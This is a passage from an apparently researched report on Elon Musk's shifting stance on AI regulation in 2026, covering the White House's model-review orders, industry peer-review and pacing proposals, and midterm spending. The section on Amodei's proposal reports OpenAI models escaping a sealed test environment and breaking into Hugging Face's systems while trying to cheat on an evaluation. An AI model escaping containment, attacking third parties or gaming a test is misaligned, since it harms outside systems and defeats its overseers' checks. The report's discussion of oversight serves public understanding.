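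Not every restriction would hurt SpaceX. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that limits on building data centers would let SpaceX double or triple its prices, because it already owned so much computing capacity. Musk answered that the contract "works both ways" and that revenue would fall if computing became cheap, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. If money determined his views, he should oppose limits on AI models more strongly than limits on new data centers. His later positions on these two kinds of limits would therefore be better evidence of his motives than his general statements about regulation.

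Musk told the governors in 2017 that shareholders push AI companies to race even when their leaders would prefer caution. He put his own AI company under that pressure in June, when SpaceX began trading on the stock market.

### Altman's changes of position

Altman is a useful comparison because he is not part of the tech right. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke the licenses. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, although the bill required no license. *Top Tech Execs Speak Kindly of Musk & Trump* (Renbarger, 2024) reports that in December 2024, a month after Trump's election, Altman said that reaching human-level AI would not be a big deal and that the risks would not really arise until machines were smarter than people. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would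 be disastrous for American leadership.

Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million from him, Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway. Its purpose was to discourage AI regulation, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Then, in September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

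Altman retreated further than Musk between 2023 and 2025, because he argued against a power he had once asked Congress to create. The two men disagree about politics and detest each other, but both were raising enormous sums to build models under a president who disliked regulation. This suggests that circumstances influenced them at least as much as ideology did. The rest of the industry moved the same way. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did.

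OpenAI may have returned to supporting rules for several reasons. A national law could spare it fifty different state laws, and an established company can afford to comply more easily than a new one. Its leaders may also have become more frightened of their own models. Altman's record does not prove he was insincere at any stage, but it shows that an AI executive can stop supporting regulation for several years without moving to the political right.

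### What commercial interest leaves unexplained

Commercial interest explains xAI's secrecy about its data, the timing of its frameworks and Musk's sudden respect for Anthropic well. It does not explain why he endorsed SB 1047 when OpenAI opposed it, or why he began warning about AI more than a year before he helped found an AI lab. It also gives him little reason to keep telling the public that AI might kill everyone while he sells shares in a company that builds it.

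xAI's neglect of safety is harder to explain by money than it first appears. Careful testing delays releases, which matters more to a company that is behind, but a safety team is cheap. Employing a hundred researchers for a year at $1 million each would cost less than three days of Anthropic's original rent. Fixing Grok's image tool early would have spared the company a scandal, and Anthropic's success suggests that a reputation for caution does not drive customers away.

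Musk's theory of safety probably explains more of this neglect than greed does. He thinks that an AI system that seeks the truth will be safe, that formal safety teams are mostly for show, and that the technology is best in the hands of someone he trusts, usually himself. A person who believed this could sincerely fear extinction and still see little need for the tests and outside checks that his company lacked. His emphasis on truth is harder to reconcile with the company's decision to set its limit for dishonesty at one answer in two.

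## May and June 2026: the cancelled order on reviewing new models

In the spring of 2026, Trump's officials took up government testing of powerful AI models before release, an idea they had dismissed a year earlier. They did so because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Mythos could also exploit such flaws without human help, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

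Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 50 organizations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to 70 more organizations, although no rule required the company to seek its approval.

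Safety advocates had hoped that Musk would persuade Trump's officials to consider federal testing. The officials eventually did so because one of Musk's competitors had built a model that could break into computers. Working attacks on real software were much harder to dismiss than a forecast about losing control of AI.

### The early-access agreements

On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing without safeguards is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft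 and xAI* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to reflect Trump's priorities.

So five leading developers had agreed to some form of testing before Trump was due to sign anything. Musk's company was one of them.

### What the draft order proposed

Some officials wanted to go much further. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, which Musk used to cite as one model for overseeing AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media.

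The final draft was far milder. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the text, under which a review would have worked roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer could ask whether a model it was building qualified.
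3. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that they could use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have designed this framework in consultation with several other officials, including the head of NIST. Under the draft, the 90 days would have come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might have waited longer. Most news reports described the 90 days as a wait before public release.

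The drafters also wrote that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) called the order "about as mild an intervention" as a serious response could be. But they warned that a company that took part would release its model later than one that did not, and that CAISI might not have the staff to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

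The classified tests covered only cyberattacks, while Biden's order had also dealt with biological weapons and with models that evade human control. The draft therefore left out loss of human control, the danger Musk had warned about longest. An official could support the whole draft without believing that AI might cause extinction.

### May 20 and 21

The White House began giving companies details on the evening of Tuesday, May 19, according to Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Officials also briefed Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March. He told them he could live with the order, though he wanted a shorter window, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report. The Post's reporting and a Politico report, Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*,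 supply most of what is known about the next two days:

- **Wednesday, May 20:** The White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon.
- **Wednesday night:** Officials argued until late about how much the order would burden the industry. Sacks began to raise concerns that the voluntary reviews might become mandatory.
- **Thursday morning:** Sacks telephoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a senior White House official told Politico. Trump then told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it".
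- **About three hours before the ceremony:** The White House called it off, while some executives were already flying to Washington.
- **Thursday afternoon:** Trump spoke by phone with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, then told his staff that the order could not move forward, according to one of the Post's sources.

Lobbying may not have been the only reason for the delay. Four people told Politico that it happened partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were planning to send less senior people.

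### Whether Musk helped to stop it

The reports agree that Sacks intervened, but they differ about Musk. *Silicon override* cites three unnamed people who said that Musk, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders warned Trump that the reviews could hold back AI, and that such calls helped persuade him not to sign. But one of the three said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg came after the postponement. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, placed the conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning but did not report what Musk said. Semafor's unnamed sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the order. Politico named only Sacks and mentioned opposition from "some other industry leaders".

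Musk denied it on X. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had also talked to Trump only afterward (Pigman 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

None of these accounts includes a document or call record. The unnamed officials may have known whom Trump talked to, but some of them had worked on the order for weeks and had a reason to blame outsiders for its failure. Musk had an obvious reason to deny involvement, but his denial is specific and on the record, and the Post's own source supports him on the timing. Frazier and Rozenshtein also do not list his company among the five invited, which makes it slightly more plausible that he had not seen the text.

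Both sides could be partly right. Trump may have postponed the signing because of Sacks and then heard from Musk before shelving the order for longer. Musk could have warned him against government vetting in general without having read the draft.

Later accounts have not settled whether Musk was involved. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) repeats the claim that he joined an overnight pressure campaign but offers no new evidence. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes the cancellation to warnings from AI companies and Sacks and does not mention Musk.

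If Musk did argue against the order, this would be the most damaging episode in his record on AI. He would have opposed voluntary reviews less than two years after supporting a California bill with financial penalties. SpaceX was then a few weeks from going public and had just leased a data center to Anthropic, so commercial interest would be a natural explanation.

If his denial is accurate, he did nothing to stop the order. But he was not following the administration's first serious attempt at the kind of oversight he had been calling for since 2014, and he did not know what was in it even after the two men had spoken. There is no account of him urging Trump to sign it. That fits the low priority he gave AI rules in 2025, and it is much weaker evidence of bad faith than lobbying against the order would be.

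### Sacks's objection

Sacks argued that voluntary reviews would become mandatory in practice, because companies would feel they needed the government's approval before a release. He told Trump that a later administration could abuse the system, that reviews might delay small updates, and that China could take the lead in the meantime. On his podcast earlier that month, he had said that advance approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public.

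The officials who drafted the order replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind future administrations. The last point is true but only partly answers Sacks, who feared a later president would inherit a working review system and make it compulsory.

A better reply is probably that mandatory reviews face a legal obstacle. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, who saw no obvious basis in existing national security law for forcing companies to submit models. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports, which is a smaller step than demanding the models themselves. If Hogue-Spears is right, a president who wanted mandatory reviews would need Congress to authorize them.

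Sacks had a stronger case about informal pressure. The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* quotes a senior official as saying of the companies, "It wasn't mandatory, but we did get an agreement from all of them". A company that then refused would stand out, and it would know what happened to Anthropic after it quarrelled with the Pentagon.

But cancelling the order did not remove this pressure. The White House had already blocked wider access to Mythos without an order, while applying less scrutiny to GPT-5.5, a comparable OpenAI model. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an agreed process, officials would keep making such decisions case by case and through back channels. People who distrust government power therefore have good reason to prefer a written procedure.

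### Support for the order

Kahn reported that OpenAI and Anthropic favored the voluntary reviews. Some companies wanted a shorter window, and three people told Politico that industry officials had asked for 14 days.

Many of Trump's political supporters wanted something stricter. Humans First, a conservative group, organized a letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. More than 60 people signed it, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

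A poll of Republican voters published the day after the cancellation found similar views. In Kahn's paraphrase, 79 percent favored government testing of AI models before release to make sure they are safe, and 87 percent favored a power to block models that pose a national security threat. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, sponsored the poll. The second question, at least as Kahn words it, assumes that the model is a threat, which may be why blocking models was more popular than testing them. Neither question was about a voluntary system like the one in the draft. The poll is decent evidence that Republican voters did not share Sacks's hostility to testing, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

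### The order Trump signed on June 2

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. Executives at several large AI companies had told the White House that it could not put off a decision forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump approved a revised version on the night of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, according to WIRED. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

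The signed text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is nearly identical to the draft.

| Subject | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government systems | Agencies strengthen their cyber defenses; the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Unchanged |
| Agencies designing the reviews | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency, consulting the head of NIST and others | Same, but they consult the commerce secretary through the head of NIST |
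| Models covered | NSA director decides, using classified cyber tests | Unchanged |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before the same point |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | Unchanged |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorized | Unchanged |
| Criminal law | Prosecutors give priority to AI-assisted hacking | Unchanged |

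The only important change was the shorter window. This addressed the complaint about delay, but the sections that made Sacks fear the system would become mandatory remained. Trump had said in May that the order "could have been a blocker". He was evidently more concerned about speed, or whether the industry would go along, than about the principle of government review.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, but worried that officials could use the NSA's broad discretion against companies they disliked. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that OpenAI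 asked the same day for mandatory testing by CAISI, and that such a rule would also favor large, well-funded companies.

WIRED reported that once a domestic policy was settled, Bessent could explore a similar framework with China. So at least one senior official saw pre-release review as something to negotiate with Beijing, though Sacks thought it would help China in the AI race.

### A framework the public cannot read

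Agencies had 60 days to design the reviews. On August 3 the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not describe the framework they had produced, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the framework with companies the next day and planned to give details only to those taking part.

Part of the framework leaked. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but excludes open ones, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models spares the developers who would find review hardest to accommodate, but it is odd as a security measure because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

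The secrecy drew criticism from groups that usually disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which opposes most AI regulation, told Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Sacks had predicted something close to that, although companies could still legally decline to take part. Some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the process to volunteer.

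CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Outsiders therefore could not check which models qualified for review or whether officials were holding Anthropic to the same standard as its competitors.

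## July to December 2026: calls to slow down, the midterms and Musk's distance from Trump

While officials were drafting their confidential framework for reviewing new AI models, Musk proposed that AI companies review each other's new models. He made the proposal in an interview with The Economist, recorded on July 20, 2026 and published three days later.

The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that Musk said AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, but that he had decided to "look on the bright side". The magazine remarked that this choice suited his business interests. Musk expected AI to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined in about five years. He thought people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of humans.

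The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk that he used to put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript with a summary, presents him as standing by that figure. But in the exchange he said only that the risk was "not zero", and when she asked about the number again, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. He also doubted that people should use a "stop button" for AI if they had one, because he thought AI would most likely bring abundance for everyone.

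That is about as far as he has moved from the pause letter, and the reasoning is poor. A good outcome can be the most likely one and still not justify the gamble. Minton Beddoes made this point by asking whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. He fell back on the argument that people could try to make the bad outcome less likely but could not stop AI. He admitted that founding OpenAI had sped up the technology, partly because Anthropic then split off from it, but said this "wasn't really my intention". He concluded that one could be sad about it or "join the club".

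### Peer review by rival companies

Musk was building on a plan that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published on July 14. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models before release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* compares the proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves, and reports that Musk endorsed the idea. His endorsement put him at odds with Sacks, who soon called such a body a "Trojan horse".

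Musk's version was looser than Hassabis's and included China. From The Economist's account and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, it would work roughly like this:

1. The leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.
2. Before a company releases a new model, its competitors, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect it.
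3. If they find a danger, they report it to the governments in Washington and Beijing.
4. A government steps in only if the developer is not dealing with the problem.

Musk wanted this to start "immediately", and said he would even talk to Altman if he had to. In September, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, China's leader, Musk repeated the idea that American and Chinese companies should evaluate one another's models (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*).

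He gave governments so small a part because he thought an official without "deep technical understanding" would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release. This is distrust of officials' competence, and it has little to do with Thiel's fear of tyranny or Sacks's fear of regulatory capture. Governments can also reduce this problem by hiring people who have the knowledge. In 2017 Musk had expected an agency to gain the necessary insight by studying the industry.

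Peer review has advantages, since engineers at a rival company know where to look for faults and have a strong motive to find them. Including China would also answer the most common objection to American restraint, that Chinese developers would carry on regardless. Musk told The Economist there was a "good chance" that Chinese developers would eventually lead the field, and he opposed efforts by some Trump officials to ban American companies from using Chinese models.

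One of those models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out the same month. Axios said it performed at the frontier level and had weights that anyone can download and modify. Any check on such a model has to happen before release. Unlike the White House framework, Musk's plan would cover open models if the Chinese companies agreed to take part.

The difficulties are also serious:

- **Security.** A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is a weapon until somebody repairs them. The White House had already opposed wider access to Mythos, so it would hardly let a Chinese competitor have such a model early.
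- **Secrecy.** A rival could use its week or two to collect the model's answers and train its own system on them, a practice called distillation. Companies could offer access through a monitored connection and keep the weights to themselves, but this would make thorough testing harder. Musk does not seem to have said which kind of access he had in mind.
- **Conflicts of interest.** A competitor gains from delaying a release, so it might exaggerate a fault. Companies that meet every few weeks might also learn to go easy on each other.
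- **Enforcement.** Nobody could stop a release during the review. If the reviewers raised an alarm, the two governments might disagree about whether the developer had done enough.

American companies do not yet do this even among themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats but not unreleased models. Musk's company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, was not a member, though joining would have been an easy first step if he wanted regular calls about safety.

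### What Amodei proposed

The day after Musk recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. That Wednesday, Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post that mentioned the attack. He was probably referring to the hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to predict or control.

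By the end of July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to slow development. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) said the employees turned to the government because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Each company therefore needs proof that the others are slowing too.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make progress too fast to oversee. The other was the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving the same way might build lasting networks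 of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training as well as afterward.
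2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this could break competition law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, which he expected to be much harder.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The rest of the plan depends most on that step, because a company can trust a rival's promise to slow down only if someone inside the rival can confirm it.

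### What "Dario is right" committed Musk to

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that Musk's comment supported Amodei's argument but set out no policy. Musk did not promise to admit evaluators or accept a limit on capabilities, and he does not seem to have done so later.

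He qualified this by saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release the capabilities they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is quite different from what Amodei had asked for. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does little about Amodei's two worries, because a model can help build its successor before it is released, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Musk's plan for peer review has the same gap, because the review would start only when a model was nearly ready for sale.

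The two men also disagreed about China. Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation. Musk agreed that AI was moving too fast but rejected much of Amodei's remedy. He told The Economist that China would eventually overcome its chip shortage, and he was willing to let Chinese companies examine American models in advance.

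Musk could easily have shown that he meant it by using evaluators, since he controls the company. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. There is no public sign that he changed a training run or a release because of Amodei's essay.

### Trump's answer and the September accord

Trump rejected the idea on September 13, within two days of the essay's publication. Stanciuc reported that Trump, talking to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, allowed that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. Three days earlier he had dismissed the fear of extinction outright. That fear is Musk's oldest public worry, but Musk, who had helped elect Trump, does not seem to have contradicted him.

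China's response was also negative. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The accusation had some basis, since Amodei supports chip controls. Musk's cross-testing would treat Chinese companies as equals, and Beijing might have received it better. But experts told Semafor, where Ruberry's report appeared, that Trump and Xi were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal when they met.

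On September 29 Musk's company joined other large technology firms in signing a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Musk's company was not previously known to have an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary, and its commitments are much weaker than the enforceable audits in SB 1047, which Musk had supported two years earlier.

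### The midterm spending

Skeptics of the industry thought such statements mattered less than spending. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who works on AI, complained in September that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he was criticizing OpenAI, which had called for mandatory national rules while trying to weaken proposals for compulsory audits in several states. In Musk's case, the relevant money went to political campaigns.

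Musk spent more than $400 million on Republicans aligned with Trump in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. About $200 million of it supported Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. Other estimates differ, probably because they cover different groups and dates. NBC News counted around $250 million for congressional candidates, according to Rediff, while a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote of almost $500 million. By the Associated Press's figure, Musk spent over $100 million more than he had in 2024, and about forty times what he gave the Future of Life Institute for safety research in 2015.

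Musk said in November that he spent the money to help Republicans keep the Senate, so that neither party would control the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2029, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk says he's "not MAGA"*. Senators who won in 2026 will still be in office then, so this makes sense if he expected Democrats to win the presidency and the House in 2028. It is less convincing as a general defense of checks and balances, since Republicans already held the presidency and both chambers when he spent it.

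Musk did not mention AI policy in that explanation, and it was also absent from his best-known reasons for endorsing Trump. The Associated Press suggests a more self-interested motive, noting that Musk and other technology leaders sought government contracts and favorable policies on matters such as tax and AI regulation. That may be true, but it describes the group and is weak evidence of how Musk chose his candidates. It is clearer that he attached no public condition about AI safety to the money. He could have asked the candidates to support outside evaluators or Hassabis's standards body, and over $400 million of his money gave them a reason to listen.

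### After the vote

Democrats won large majorities in both chambers on November 3. They had campaigned against Musk, other technology billionaires and the spread of AI data centers. Paxton lost to James Talarico, who had made Musk's support for his opponent a campaign issue.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, then called for "a pause on advanced AI development" as soon as her party took over, along with regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Musk answered, "It's a Brave New World." He may have been alluding to Aldous Huxley's novel about a comfortable dictatorship, or just remarking on the change in Washington. He also joked that week that data centers in space looked appealing. The reply is weak evidence of his views, but he did pass up a chance to support a pause, which he had publicly recommended in 2023.

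On November 18 Musk, who had called himself "dark MAGA" at a 2024 rally, told the DealBook Summit, "I'm not MAGA", and said he felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much. He described himself as moderate, said he saw good and bad in both parties, and expected Texas to do fine under its new Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa.

He said this by video from China, where he was traveling with Trump's delegation. Trump told NBC News the next day that Musk was still "a friend of mine", but added that people who "veer from" MAGA "don't do very well", according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Calls Elon Musk 'A Friend of Mine'*. Musk did not rule out giving to Republicans again, according to the same report. Musk does not seem to have said whether he raised his cross-testing plan on the trip, and no AI agreement is publicly linked to his presence there.

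Democrats plan to investigate technology companies' dealings with the Trump administration when they take over Congress in January, and CBS News expects Musk to be one focus. "You are still getting a subpoena," Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona told him. The inquiries are mainly about contracts and favors, but if they extend to AI policy, investigators could ask for records of the May calls and establish whether Musk helped stop the order on reviewing new models.

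### Why he sounded more cautious

The Los Angeles Times column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* concluded that Musk will say "whatever curries favor with power". This plausibly explains his remarks in November, which came two weeks after the Democrats' victory and included praise for a Democrat who would soon govern the state where he has based much of his business. The remarks were not entirely new, since in July he had called his views "very centrist", according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), and had told The Economist that he "got carried away" in politics.

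A wish to please the Democrats in advance does not explain Musk's statements about AI well. He proposed peer review in July and agreed with Amodei in September, when Republicans controlled Washington and Trump was ridiculing the people who wanted to slow down. Musk had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to beat the Democrats, which someone trying to please them would not have done.

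Events explain more of Musk's change in position. In July he doubted that anyone should press a stop button, but by September he had endorsed a call for slower progress. In the meantime, OpenAI's models had attacked another company. However, Musk proposed peer review the day before the attack was disclosed, so the disclosure can't have prompted his proposal. He was following Hassabis, as he later followed Amodei. Altman and Hassabis also supported Amodei, so Musk risked little within the industry by agreeing.

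He still held his old views that AI was dangerous and that somebody outside the developer should examine it, but he had largely given up the idea that a public authority should be in charge.

| Date | Who would check developers | What would follow if they found a danger |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | A government agency | Developers slow down until it is satisfied |
| March 2023 | Outside experts, during a pause | No training beyond GPT-4, by government order if necessary |
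| November 2023 | An independent referee | The referee sounds the alarm |
| August 2024 | Independent auditors, under SB 1047 | The state can sue |
| July 2026 | Rival companies | They tell governments, which act only if the developer does not |

Musk also remained fatalistic. When he agreed with Amodei, he added that research would not slow, which was close to what he had told The Economist in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November with a set of principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) criticized people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Musk has sometimes agreed, most clearly when he backed SB 1047, but his advice to "enjoy the ride" suggests he thinks he can no longer affect the outcome.

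Commercial interest may have made his milder version of caution more attractive to him. SpaceX was leasing computers to Anthropic, and companies that keep doing research while delaying releases still need a great deal of computing power. This is a guess about his motives, and he could also believe, as many people in the industry do, that research can't be stopped.

California may soon give Musk a better chance to show what regulation he is willing to support. In November, Governor Newsom released a report recommending baseline safety standards with outside monitoring, faster incident reporting, and tests to confirm that companies can shut their models down. It also suggested giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown, which goes beyond SB 1047, the bill that Musk endorsed and Newsom vetoed in 2024. Musk does not seem to have taken a position on the report.
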